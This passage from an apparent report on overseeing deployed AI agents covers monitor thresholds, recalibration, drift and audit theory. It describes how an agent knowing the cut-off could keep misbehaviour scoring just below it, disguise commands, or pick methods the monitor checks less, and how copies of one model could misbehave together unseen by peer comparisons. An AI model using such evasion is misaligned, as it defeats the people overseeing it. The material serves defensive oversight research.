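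When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, misses on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false positives also fell. In 384 complete reruns with that sentence, the agents attempted no out-of-scope actions. These results are a best case because the added sentences contain the answer key's rules.

The answer key doesn't explain all of the errors. By Anthropic's own written standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions, because the user had never named the targets.

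Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, for example by showing it whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a study with paid testers. The results so far cover quite different kinds of work:

| Cases | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real staff sessions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
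| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% | not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 20% |
| Same requests, November 2026 (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |

The last row is the least certain. It covers only 24 out-of-scope actions, and when the researchers reran the classifier on them, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The base rate of out-of-scope actions among those that reached the classifier also fell, from 57% in April to 32% in November, when a newer model was doing the work, although the two teams labelled actions slightly differently.

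A company whose users write vague requests about shared systems should expect error rates between those in the first row and those in the last two. It has to test on its own requests to find out where in that range its rates fall.

### Longer sessions

Agents now work for much longer at a time than they used to, so a monitor calibrated on short sessions may have to judge long ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of a record affects its suspicion score. They started with records of an agent that reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. Each honest record had a counterpart that differed only in containing a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. The researchers then added unrelated email and file searches until some records were over 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

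A monitor rated each record from 1 to 5. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave honest records higher scores than bad ones. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to monitors rating everything as suspicious when they can't keep track of the facts.

In their remedy, one model extracts the relevant facts into a short ledger, and another judges only the ledger. This brought the gap at 50,000 tokens to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. However, the researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind, so the method may not help with violations nobody has anticipated.

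The records were artificial, and the monitors were Claude models from 2024 and 2025, so newer monitors may do better. In the study with paid testers, auto mode's block rate did not change with session length, but its classifier sees only part of each session, which keeps the input short. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found large differences between monitor models. Of seven that were near-perfect on short sessions, two were barely better than chance on long ones.

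A monitor that fails on long sessions can also worsen the results for short ones. Suppose a tenth of the example company's sessions are long, and the monitor gives these an average score of 2 whether they are honest or bad. The absolute threshold would flag about 2,800 honest long sessions. In a top-500 list, honest long sessions would fill about 485 places, and reviewers would find fewer than five of the 20 bad sessions.

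### From test cases to real ones

Real examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce, so developers often tune monitors on invented ones. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested whether this works for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the user wouldn't accept. Language models wrote 2,000 transcripts, half of which contained scheming, and the researchers used these to choose among 15 sets of instructions and three monitor models. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 transcripts from agents that ran real code in closed test environments.

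The monitors chosen on invented transcripts did well on the more realistic ones. Their detection rate, averaged over false positive rates from 0% to 20%, was 85–87%. Guessing would average 10%, and the monitor in the running example would average about 92%.

When people or programs kept rewriting the best instructions to fix particular mistakes, results on the realistic transcripts mostly stayed the same or got worse, because the instructions had started to fit quirks of the invented data. Tuning on 1,000 of the realistic transcripts instead gave 81%, so the invented data doesn't seem to be what limits these monitors.

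The test was still easier than real monitoring in two ways. The agents schemed because the researchers had told them to, and the test set left out sessions in which the agent failed at its secret task, which were about half of the sessions with such a task. The result also concerns only how well the monitors rank sessions, so it doesn't show that a cut-off chosen on invented transcripts would have the same false positive rate on real ones.

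Cut-offs seem to carry over less well than rankings. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. At those thresholds, one detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected. When they calibrated on 200 prompts from real users instead, the rates were closer to the target, so the small size of the curated set wasn't the main cause of the higher rates.

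Sometimes even the ranking fails to carry over. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one set of agent records and tested them on another. All had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. One of them had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second set, where it learned to recognise fixed phrases in the attacks. A language model that was simply told to judge whether each action served the user's goal reached 0.93 on the second set, although the developers of those instructions had already tried them on that set.

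### Noticing that something has changed

About 100 of the company's sessions finish every ten minutes, and their average score has a standard error of 0.1, so a rise of half a point in that average would be noticeable almost at once.

With so much data, the harder problem is deciding which changes matter. The average over a week has a standard error of only 0.003, so a rise of 0.01 would be statistically significant, yet it would add only about 14 flags a week.

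The number of honest sessions flagged can also differ between two changes that raise the average score equally. If all honest scores rose by 0.1, the absolute threshold would flag about 660 honest sessions. If a tenth of them rose by a full point and the rest stayed the same, the average would still rise by 0.1, but the threshold would flag about 1,020. The company should therefore track the share of sessions above the threshold as well as the average.

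Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would sound about eight times a week if nothing had changed. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the problem as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and keeps betting that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. If nothing has changed, an alarm set to sound at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding, however long the betting goes on.

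*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) used such a test for robots. The test detected a change in camera angle in all 100 trials, after about 22 time steps on average. In 300 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft with no change, it raised two false alarms.

A drift test doesn't show whether a change is harmful, because honest scores can rise for perfectly good reasons. For that, someone has to label sessions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number of human labels by combining them with an automatic judge's verdicts. The general idea is

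estimated bad rate = judge's bad rate on all sessions + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on a random sample,

where a verdict is 1 for bad and 0 for honest. The second term corrects the judge's bias. In a trial with a question-answering model that began to receive questions too hard for it, the method raised the alarm sooner and kept false alarms below the 15% target. It suits common problems better than rare ones. At the example company's base rate, a random sample of 500 sessions would contain a bad one only about one week in ten, so the sample would hardly ever catch the judge missing one.

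Once a test raises an alarm, the company needs to find the cause. It can run the current monitor on last month's sessions, and if their scores have changed, a change in the monitor is the cause. If they haven't, the company can give the old and new agents the same tasks and compare their scores. Meanwhile, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the company may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions.

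### A threshold for each type of work

Separate thresholds stop a change in one type of work from affecting the others. In the example with long sessions, the company could give 450 places to short sessions and 50 to long ones. Reviewers would then find about 12 bad sessions, nearly all of them short, instead of fewer than five. Most bad long sessions would still get through because the monitor would be no better at detecting them, but the company would at least know that it needs a better monitor for long sessions.

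With absolute thresholds, each type of work needs its own calibration set. Confirming 600 honest sessions for each of 20 types would cost the company $240,000. Separate rankings need no labels, but someone has to divide the 500 places among the types, and dividing them by traffic ignores how much damage each type can do.

A new type of work has neither labelled cases nor past scores. Until it has some, the company can read a larger share of its sessions or keep the agents away from anything they could seriously damage.

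### Recalibrating on recent cases

When the scores of honest sessions shift, the company can choose a new absolute threshold from recent sessions. Raising the threshold takes little work because the company only has to consider sessions that scored above the old one.

In the example with 1,908 flags, reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged sessions and find that about 496 are honest. The company wants to cut its roughly 1,895 false alarms to 500, or 26% of them. It therefore sets the new threshold at the score that 26% of the honest sessions in the sample exceed, which is roughly the 131st-highest. The review uses one week's normal budget and should bring false alarms to within about 15% of the target.

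Lowering a threshold is harder because nobody has read the sessions below it. If all scores fell by half a point, the company would have only 114 flags and time for 386 more reviews. It could use that time to read the highest-scored unflagged sessions, which would show how far it can safely lower the threshold.

Recalibration restores the false positive rate but not the gap between honest and bad scores. In the example, the new threshold is about 3.08 and catches 47% of bad sessions, the same share as the ranking. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the same effect with real detectors. On Llama-2, MTK's original threshold caught 96.5% of attacks but flagged nearly 24% of real users' harmless prompts. Recalibration cut false positives to 5.4%, but detection fell to 57%.

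The loss was uneven across types of attack. On Llama-3, the recalibrated detector caught 94–96% of some types but 0.2% of another, even though its AUC for that type was 0.92. A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect on detection. For one type of attack on Llama-2, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The company should therefore check detection separately for each kind of misbehaviour it knows about after every recalibration.

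Recalibration works less well without labels. Abbasi and colleagues reset their thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions of the new kind of work so that the detectors flagged the same share of sessions as before, which amounts to using a relative threshold. This reduced one detector's average false positive rate to 22–31%, still far too high for most purposes. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, another detector caught only 12–27% of them at its new threshold.

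### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of work has changed, the company can keep its old calibration set and count some cases more heavily. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues worked this out for conformal methods in 2019. Each calibration case gets the weight

w = share of its type in current work / share of its type in the calibration set,

and the threshold is the score that sessions with 0.5% of the total weight exceed.

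Suppose database maintenance, whose honest sessions score one point higher than others, was 10% of the work at calibration and is now 30%. The old threshold, set at about 2.86 for a 0.5% false positive rate, now flags about 1.1% of honest sessions. Weighting each maintenance case in the calibration data by 3 and every other case by 0.78 raises the threshold to about 3.17 and returns the rate to 0.5%, without anyone having to read new sessions.

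Weighting makes estimates from the calibration set less precise. A standard measure of the set's effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, the effective size of the 10,000 cases is about 6,900. If maintenance had grown from 1% to 30%, it would be only about 1,050, because a hundred maintenance cases would carry 30% of the weight.

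Reweighting also works only if honest maintenance sessions still score as they used to, so it can't correct for a new agent model or a new monitor. It also can't help with a completely new type of work, because there are no old cases to count more heavily.

### Adjusting the threshold after every session

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes recalibration continuous. The overseer reads the threshold from a calibration set as usual, but changes the tolerated share a after every session:

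new a = old a + γ × (α − e).

Here α is the target share of false alarms, γ is a step size, and e is 1 if the session was a false alarm and 0 if it wasn't. This is close to quantile tracking, but it counts only false alarms instead of every flag, so a flag that uncovers a bad session doesn't push the threshold up. In the long run, the share of false alarms settles at the target even if scores keep shifting.

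The overseer knows e for every session as long as reviewers read every flag, because an unflagged session can't be a false alarm. But reviewers may need days to get through the queue, and the threshold can't adapt faster than they read. If they fail to recognise that a flagged session is bad, the method counts it as a false alarm and makes the monitor less sensitive to sessions like it.

As with quantile tracking, the step size must be chosen carefully when the target is as low as 0.5%. With γ = 0.005, a single false alarm reduces a from 0.5% to 0.0025%. This raises the example's threshold to about 4.06, where the monitor catches only 14% of bad sessions, and a takes 199 sessions without a false alarm to recover. A second false alarm in that time would push a below zero, and the system would stop flagging for a while. A step a hundred times smaller avoids these jumps, but the threshold would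 take about a day to adjust to a half-point shift, even if reviewers judged each flag immediately.

Like any recalibration, the method controls only false alarms. After the scores of honest sessions rise by half a point, it too catches 47% of bad sessions.

### Following a slow decline

All these remedies can hide a gradual worsening, as an agent's rolling baseline can. Suppose the company's agents behave slightly worse each week, so the average score rises by 0.02 a week. In the first week, this adds about 30 flags to the usual 513, which is not much more than the normal variation, and recalibration removes them. After a year, the average score has risen by about one point. A threshold recalibrated every week, or a ranking, would still flag about 500 sessions, but a session would now need a score of about 3.6 to be flagged. The original threshold would flag over 6,000 sessions.

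Human labels don't necessarily prevent this. Recalibration uses sessions that reviewers have confirmed as honest, and reviewers who see the same small liberty every day may start to see it as normal. The company can test for this by having them review year-old sessions again, without saying how old they are, and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

The scores may not show the decline either. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested monitors that look for surprising individual steps. They detected abrupt changes in an agent's goal with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.86 on four of five datasets, but none detected a slow drift. Only a check of whether the whole run was consistent with itself detected the drift, and it did so weakly.

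The company can keep running its original threshold as a fixed reference and count the sessions it would flag, without sending those flags to reviewers. Once that count has doubled, someone should read a sample of the extra sessions before the working threshold moves any further. Each new version of the monitor also has to rescore the original calibration sessions, because otherwise a change in the monitor would look like a change in the agents.

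## What audits of taxpayers and firms show about incentives

The threshold itself can also shift scores, because those being monitored may change their behaviour if they know about it and want to avoid review. Economists have studied this in taxpayers who hide income and firms that hide pollution. A tax office can examine only a small share of returns, and it wants its choice to deter cheating as well as detect it.

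### A known cut-off

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared two ways of choosing tax returns to audit. Under a random rule, every return has the same chance of being audited. Under a cut-off rule, the tax office audits only people who report income below a set level. They showed that random rules never do better than cut-off rules, and that cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports if taxes and fines are fixed sums.

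With ordinary taxes, the rule lets people who earn more than the cut-off underreport their income without being audited. Suppose the cut-off is $50,000 and the tax rate is 30%. Someone who earned $40,000 gains nothing by reporting $30,000, because an audit is certain, but someone who earned $80,000 reports exactly $50,000, avoids an audit and saves $9,000 in tax.

Engineering & Science (1986), Caltech's magazine, points out that the tax office therefore audits only people who have no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money. The office still has to carry them out, because otherwise high earners would report even less. Every flag is a false alarm, so the policy looks like a complete failure when measured by precision.

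An agent that knew the example company's cut-off of 2.576, and could predict its own score, could likewise do anything that scores 2.57 without being flagged. The threshold would still limit the harm in each session if scores track harm closely, but it would limit very little if the agent can lower its score just by rewording its commands.

The company could look for a pile-up of sessions just below the line. In a normal week, about 165 sessions score no more than 0.1 below it. If the 13 bad sessions that the company usually catches all moved there, the count would rise to 178. That increase is only about one standard deviation, so the pile-up would take around two months to show clearly.

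### Ten firms and two audits

Suppose ten firms each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and owe a tax of $1 for each tonne they report. A regulator can audit two firms a year. An audited firm pays $3 for each tonne it hid, which covers the unpaid tax and a fine.

If the regulator picks the two firms at random, each has a 20% chance of an audit whatever it does. Hiding one more tonne saves $1 and costs $0.60 on average (20% of $3), so a firm that cares only about money hides all 100 tonnes.

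Now suppose the regulator estimates each firm's emissions from outside, with an error of up to 20 tonnes in either direction, all errors being equally likely. It audits the two firms with the largest gaps between estimated and reported emissions. A firm's risk then depends on how much it hides compared with the other nine:

| Compared with each of the others, the firm hides | Chance of audit by lot | Chance of audit by ranking |
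|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes less | 20% | 0.1% |
| 4 tonnes less | 20% | 11% |
| the same | 20% | 20% |
| 4 tonnes more | 20% | 30% |
| 20 tonnes more | 20% | 70% |

The regulator still does two audits, but hiding more now raises a firm's own risk. Because the errors span 40 tonnes, each extra tonne adds about 1/40 to the chance of an audit, and an audit costs the firm $3 for every tonne it has hidden. If all firms hide h tonnes, one more tonne therefore costs a firm, on average,

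0.2 × $3 + (1/40) × $3 × h = $0.60 + $0.075 × h.

At h = 20 this is $2.10, more than the $1 saved, so each firm has a reason to hide less than the others. They stop cutting back when the cost falls to $1, at about 5.3 tonnes. With the same number of audits, the firms hide about a twentieth as much as they would under a lottery.

A fixed threshold could deter hiding equally well here. If the regulator audited every firm with an estimated gap above 17.3 tonnes, a firm hiding 5.3 tonnes would again have a 20% chance of an audit, and each further tonne hidden would add 1/40 to that chance. Both kinds of threshold deter firms by making the risk of an audit depend on their behaviour. The ranking's advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to work out where to set the cutoff.

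### The score that ranks American tax returns

The US tax authority, the IRS, ranks returns for examination by their "discriminant function" (DIF) score. It develops the scoring formula from audits of randomly chosen returns, which show what honest and dishonest returns look like when no earlier score has been used to select them.

Taxpayers may guess that unusually large deductions attract attention, but they can't calculate how large is too large because the IRS keeps the formula secret. There are also so many returns that no single taxpayer can noticeably move the cut-off. To each taxpayer, the ranking therefore works much like a fixed threshold at an unknown level. Competition is easier to see in a small group, where one firm's honesty can visibly raise another's risk of being audited. Most experiments have used small groups.

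### Audit tournaments in the laboratory

*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops two rules that choose whom to audit by comparing people with one another, and tests them in experiments. People reported more honestly under these rules than under random audits. The researchers suggest that competition to avoid audits could help explain why most people comply most of the time, even though audits are rare and expected penalties are low.

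*Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) reports a fuller test with 120 students at Purdue University, who played 25 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, every student chose an output between 0 and 40 units. Each unit earned its producer one experimental dollar, worth 25 cents, but the group's total output imposed a cost on all five members. The students then reported their output and paid 0.70 experimental dollars for each unit they reported.

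The computer inspected two of the five students in each group. In half the groups it chose them at random. In the other half it estimated each student's output, with a random error of up to 17 units, and inspected the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report. Anyone caught hiding u units paid the reporting cost they had avoided plus u²/40, so the penalty grew disproportionately with the amount hidden.

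| | By lot | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Units hidden, predicted by theory | 21 | 8.9 |
| Units hidden, average | 15 | 4 |
| Units hidden, last five rounds | 19 | 4 |
| Students hiding something in a given round | 81% | 74% |
| Units found per inspection | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Ranking cut the amount hidden by about 70%, and the difference grew as students gained experience. Under the lottery, students hid their entire output in under 9% of cases in the first five rounds and over 35% in the last five, while under ranking they very rarely did so. Output was also slightly lower under ranking, which theory had not predicted, and the groups achieved 77% of the maximum benefit, compared with 61% under the lottery.

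But ranking only reduced the share of people who cheated from 81% to 74%, which wasn't statistically significant. Its main effect was that people told smaller lies. This helps if harm grows with the size of the lie, as it does with hidden pollution, but it helps less with misbehaviour that has no smaller version, such as leaking a password.

Each inspection under ranking also uncovered far less, because there was less to find. An overseer who judged the two rules by what reviewers find would choose the lottery, even though it deterred much less. If a threshold led the example company's agents to cut their bad sessions from 20 a week to 10, reviewers would find about seven instead of 13, and the monitor might seem to have got worse.

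The experiment suits ranking in one important way, because the computer's estimate was right on average for every student and nobody could bias it.

### When honest cases differ

Real overseers rarely have such an estimate. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2025), in *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, tested what happens without one. In each of 30 rounds, 200 participants in Brno received incomes drawn at random between 0 and 200 Czech crowns and chose how much to declare. The tax was 60% of declared income, and an audit took everything undeclared. The average chance of an audit was designed to be 40% under each of three rules:

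- by lot, with the same chance for everyone;
- by declared income, with a higher chance for people who declared less than the other four in their group;
- by undeclared income, with a higher chance for people who hid more than the others. This stands in for a tax office with a noisy but unbiased estimate of true income.

People hid about 48 crowns on average under the lottery, 38 when the audit chance depended on declared income and 27 when it depended on undeclared income. Both relative rules reduced cheating, but by less than in the American experiment. One reason is that participants declared about half their income under the lottery, while theory predicted that someone interested only in average earnings would declare nothing.

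The rule based on declared income also audited the wrong people. In theory, someone with no income, and so nothing to hide, faces a 60% chance of an audit under this rule, while someone who earns 200 crowns and hides 100 of them faces only a 20% chance. In the experiment, too, poorer people were audited more often. The rule raised about 52.5 crowns per person in taxes and fines, compared with 50.9 under the lottery, a difference that could be due to chance.

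People who knew their incomes were high could declare an ordinary amount and keep the rest. An agent whose honest work looks unusually harmless has similar room to misbehave before it stands out. An agent doing database maintenance, meanwhile, gets reviewed even when nothing is wrong. Sorting agents by type of work reduces this problem. The remaining differences within each group matter most if the agents know about them and the overseer doesn't.

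### Against a fixed cut-off

A relative rule can outperform random selection simply because it targets suspicious cases. Comparing it with a fixed threshold, which also targets them, is more useful, but there is less evidence on that comparison.

The theoretical case for comparing firms with each other depends on shocks that affect all of them. If unusual weather made every plant in the ten-firm example look 10 tonnes cleaner than it is, the ranking would stay the same. But with the fixed threshold of 17.3 tonnes, a firm hiding 5.3 tonnes would no longer face any risk, and firms that noticed would hide about 10 tonnes instead. If the weather made every plant look 10 tonnes dirtier, the regulator would want to audit four or five firms instead of two.

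*Tax Evasion as a Global Game (TEGG) in the laboratory* (Sanchez Villalba, 2007) makes the same argument about incomes. With a fixed cut-off, the tax office audits too many honest firms when a whole industry has a bad year, and too few dishonest ones when the industry has a good year. Comparing declarations helps, because a firm that declares a bad year while its competitors declare a good one is probably lying.

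His experiment, at University College London in 2006, had 76 participants and 20 rounds. In each round, they chose between evading tax and complying, under the neutral labels Y and Z, and received a hint about how strict the tax office was. Under the cut-off rule, only their own choice and the office's strictness affected their earnings. Under the comparison rule, participants played in randomly matched pairs, and evading paid less if the partner complied. He set the payoffs so that the tax office should do the same number of audits under both rules.

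In the version where complying was the better choice, a moderately strict office missed evaders in 35% of cases under the cut-off rule and 19% under the comparison rule. In the version where evading was better, the figures were 13% and 12%.

However, the stakes were tiny, as one point was worth a twentieth of a penny. In the first version under the cut-off rule, people whose hint suggested moderate strictness earned 654 points by complying and an average of 653 by evading. They chose to evade about 55% of the time, which is unsurprising given the one-point difference. Under the comparison rule, evading could lower average earnings by as much as 62 points, depending on what the partner did. The experiment supports the idea that uncertainty about others can discourage cheating, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be with larger sums.

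Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015) also compared competition with a fixed standard, in experiments where firms competed to avoid being targeted for future audits. They conclude that competition is an important reason such targeting works.

### Agreeing to cheat together

A relative rule gives the whole group a reason to cheat equally. If all ten firms hide their full 100 tonnes, each still has only a 20% chance of an audit and gains $40 on average, compared with about $2 when they compete.

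Competition makes this agreement hard to keep. A firm that secretly hides only 80 tonnes while the others hide 100 has almost no chance of an audit and gains nearly $80. Every firm can double its profit by hiding slightly less than it agreed to, so the firms need a way to detect and punish any firm that breaks the agreement.

In other situations the agreement can hold without enforcement. *Tax compliance as a coordination game* (Alm and McKee, 2004) models tax compliance as a choice whose best option depends on what others choose. Sanchez Villalba's comparison rule has this structure. Against a moderately strict office, in the version where complying was the better choice, evading earned 655 points if the partner also evaded and 651 if the partner complied, while complying always earned 654. If each partner expects the other to evade, neither has a reason to comply. His participants could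 not talk to each other, which made it harder to settle on joint evasion.

The students at Purdue had a better opportunity to coordinate, because they stayed in the same groups for 25 rounds and saw each other's reports. If all five members of a group had hidden 21 units, each would have gained about 4.4 experimental dollars a round from hiding, compared with about 1.6 at the level they chose. They never got close to hiding that much, and the amount hidden stayed roughly constant. Competition therefore seems fairly robust against a silent understanding between people who can't make a deal. It may not be robust against people who can, or against copies of one AI model that make the same choice without any deal.

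A fixed threshold prevents joint cheating only if the regulator has the budget for enough audits. If all ten firms hide 100 tonnes, all ten exceed the 17.3-tonne limit. When the regulator can audit all of them, the agreement costs each firm $300 to save $100. But if it can still do only two audits, it has to choose from ten equally suspicious firms, and each firm's risk of an audit goes back to 20%.

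### What audits by lot add

The lottery did worst in these experiments, but unlike targeted audits, it leaves people who know their score is low at some risk of an audit, and it gives the overseer a fair sample. Targeted audits give results only for cases that already looked suspicious, which *The double dividend of relative auditing* cites as one reason to study relative audits in laboratories.

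Everyone has to face a real risk of being audited. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some participants in advance that they would be audited. Those participants complied more, but the others worked out that they were safe and complied less, and overall compliance fell. An overseer who announces which agents are under review this month may get the same result.

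People can also misread random audits. Under the lottery at Purdue, students were more likely to hide everything just after an inspection, as if that made another one less likely. In Brno, people declared about 5 crowns less after an audit.

Outside the laboratory, audits usually have the opposite effect. Fišar and colleagues mention one explanation, that audits teach people who made honest mistakes not to repeat them, while deliberate cheats hardly react. Laboratory games are so simple that few people make honest mistakes.

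*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally made people report more tax afterwards, while cheaper audits by mail sometimes made them report less. One possible reason is that a superficial audit shows people how much it overlooks. If so, doing more reviews at lower quality could weaken deterrence even while finding more bad cases.

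Audits can also push people towards whatever the auditors check less. In Chile, auctions for government contracts went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many violations in them. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz) found that audited agencies then used fewer auctions, which reduced competition between suppliers and may have raised prices. Even an honest agency could respond this way, because auctions had more rules to break. An AI agent under pressure to avoid flags might similarly choose a worse method that the monitor checks less.

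### Whether AI agents would respond

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. The results may still predict how other people behave, since Alm, Bloomquist and McKee found nearly identical patterns of compliance among students and non-students. Applying them to AI agents is a much bigger step, because it requires agents to know something about the rule, change their behaviour because of it, and lose something when a reviewer catches them.

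Agents can learn about a rule from documentation, from training, or from the monitor. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, for instance, the agent receives the reason. A relative rule is harder to learn from experience than an absolute one, because an agent usually can't see how suspicious other agents looked.

The second condition may hold in training even if it doesn't in use. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions can't learn from having been caught. But if its developer penalises flagged sessions during training, the next version will tend to get lower scores, either by behaving better or by hiding the same behaviour more effectively. The students at Purdue could lower their average estimated gap only by telling smaller lies, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

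The third condition is the weakest. A fine means nothing to an agent that owns nothing, and ending a session may not matter to it either. If an agent does care about the outcome, misbehaviour is a bad bet when

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from misbehaving.

In the running example, a lottery of 500 reviews would give each bad session a 0.5% chance of review. Even if reviewers recognised every bad session, the loss from being caught would have to be 200 times the gain to deter the agent. With either kind of threshold, the chance of review is 66% and the loss has to be only about 1.5 times the gain, provided the agent can't lower its score by disguising what it does. The audit chance in both the Purdue and Brno experiments was 40%, so a lottery at the company's budget would probably deter far less than the audits in those experiments did.

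The lesson applies most directly to the companies that supply agents. Suppose the example company buys agents from ten suppliers, closely examines the two whose agents look most suspicious each quarter, and withholds payment for violations. Like the ten firms, the suppliers know the rule, remember past audits and lose money when the company catches a violation. But unlike the participants in these experiments, they could try to avoid examination by training their agents to look harmless to the monitor or by making a rival's agents look worse.

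## When many agents misbehave together

The firms in the pollution example found it hard to cheat together because each could double its profit by secretly hiding a little less than the others. Copies of one AI model may have no such reason to compete, and they may not need an agreement to misbehave together.

### Three ways of acting alike

Agents can collude in the everyday sense by agreeing on a plan, for instance that one will write flawed code and another will approve it. They need some way to exchange messages, though they might hide these in ordinary text.

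In tacit coordination, agents act together without any agreement. Each does what it expects the others to do, or follows what others have visibly done. The economist Thomas Schelling described how two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't talk beforehand may both go to the main railway station at noon because it seems the obvious choice. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point.

Copies of one model can also make the same choice without communicating or considering each other. They share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so similar instructions tend to produce similar actions. If one copy decides it is allowed to switch off a slow logging service, many others may decide the same that week.

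As a way to prevent misbehaviour, cutting the channels between agents makes agreements harder and stops agents from imitating examples they can see, but it does nothing about copies that reason alike. These differences matter little for a threshold, because many scores change together in all three cases.

### Why comparison with peers misses a shared change

A peer-group rule flags an agent if its score s is far enough above the group's mean m, measured in standard deviations d. If every agent's score rises by the same amount a, the mean also rises by a and the standard deviation stays the same, so

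((s + a) − (m + a)) / d = (s − m) / d.

The agents' distances and ranking stay the same however large a is, so the rule gives the same result whether every agent has started leaking data or none has.

A change in only part of the group is partly hidden too, an effect that statisticians call masking. Suppose a share p of the agents all score D points higher than before, and the rest all have the same score. The mean rises by p × D, which leaves each deviating agent (1 − p) × D above it. The standard deviation is D × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives the distance of each deviating agent:

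√((1 − p) / p).

D has cancelled out, so the distance depends only on how many agents deviate and not on how far they go:

| Share of agents that deviate | Distance of each from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 |

Once more than 10% of agents deviate, none of them is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. The limit for small groups is the same effect with a single deviating agent. In practice honest agents differ from one another, which increases the standard deviation, so the average deviating agent is even fewer standard deviations from the mean. When 80% deviate, the honest agents are 2 standard deviations below the mean, and a rule that flags distance in either direction would flag them first.

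### What the median repairs

Measuring distance from the median solves the problem as long as most of the group is honest. Take the ten maintenance agents again, nine with average scores of about 1 and one with an average of 5. Suppose that more of them move to 5, starting with those that had the highest scores:

| Agents at 5 | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Distance from the median, in scaled MADs |
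|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The median depends only on the agents in the middle of the list, and those are still honest when up to four of the ten agents deviate. With five deviating, the median is 3, halfway between the two groups, and the typical distance from it is 2, so no agent stands out. With six, the median is 5 and the four honest agents are the outliers.

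A more sophisticated formula can't fix this if it only compares the agents with each other, because it has to treat some group as normal, and the largest group is the natural choice. If five of the ten agents score 5, a person looking at the scores would at least see two clusters and could ask what separates them, but if all ten score 5, there is only one cluster to see.

The median therefore protects well against a few bad agents but poorly against a fault in the model they all run on. An update to that model could raise the share of agents that misbehave from zero to nearly 100% overnight.

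### A surge from 20 to 5,000 bad sessions

Suppose such an update raises the number of bad sessions at the example company from 20 to 5,000 a week, out of the usual 100,000, but doesn't change how honest or bad sessions score.

The absolute threshold of 2.576 now flags about 3,800 sessions instead of 513, a count high enough to raise the alarm by itself. Around 3,320 of the flagged sessions are bad.

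The top-500 list still has 500 sessions, but about 499 of them are bad. Reviewers miss the other 4,500 bad sessions, or 90%, compared with a third in a normal week. The warning sign is that precision jumps from 2.6% to nearly 100%. Reviewers who start from the top would notice quickly, because practically all of the first 20 sessions would be bad, compared with about five in a normal week. Even reviewers who recognised only 13.6% of bad sessions, the rate in the experiment with dangerous commands, would report about 68 instead of two. But someone has to record these verdicts and compare them with earlier weeks. A weekly report that gave only the number of sessions reviewed would look normal.

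A rule based on distance from the average does worse still. The next table adds a rule that flags every session at least 2.576 standard deviations above that week's mean:

| Bad sessions in the week | Flags, absolute threshold | Flags, distance rule | Bad sessions flagged, absolute | Bad sessions flagged, distance rule | Bad sessions flagged, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 513 | 509 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
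| 5,000 | 3,800 | 2,100 | 66% | 41% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 13,700 | 1,040 | 66% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 33,500 | 42 | 66% | 0.1% | 1% |

When half the sessions are bad, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a session needs a score above 6.1 to be flagged. Only 42 sessions score that high, so reviewers would have fewer sessions to check than usual.

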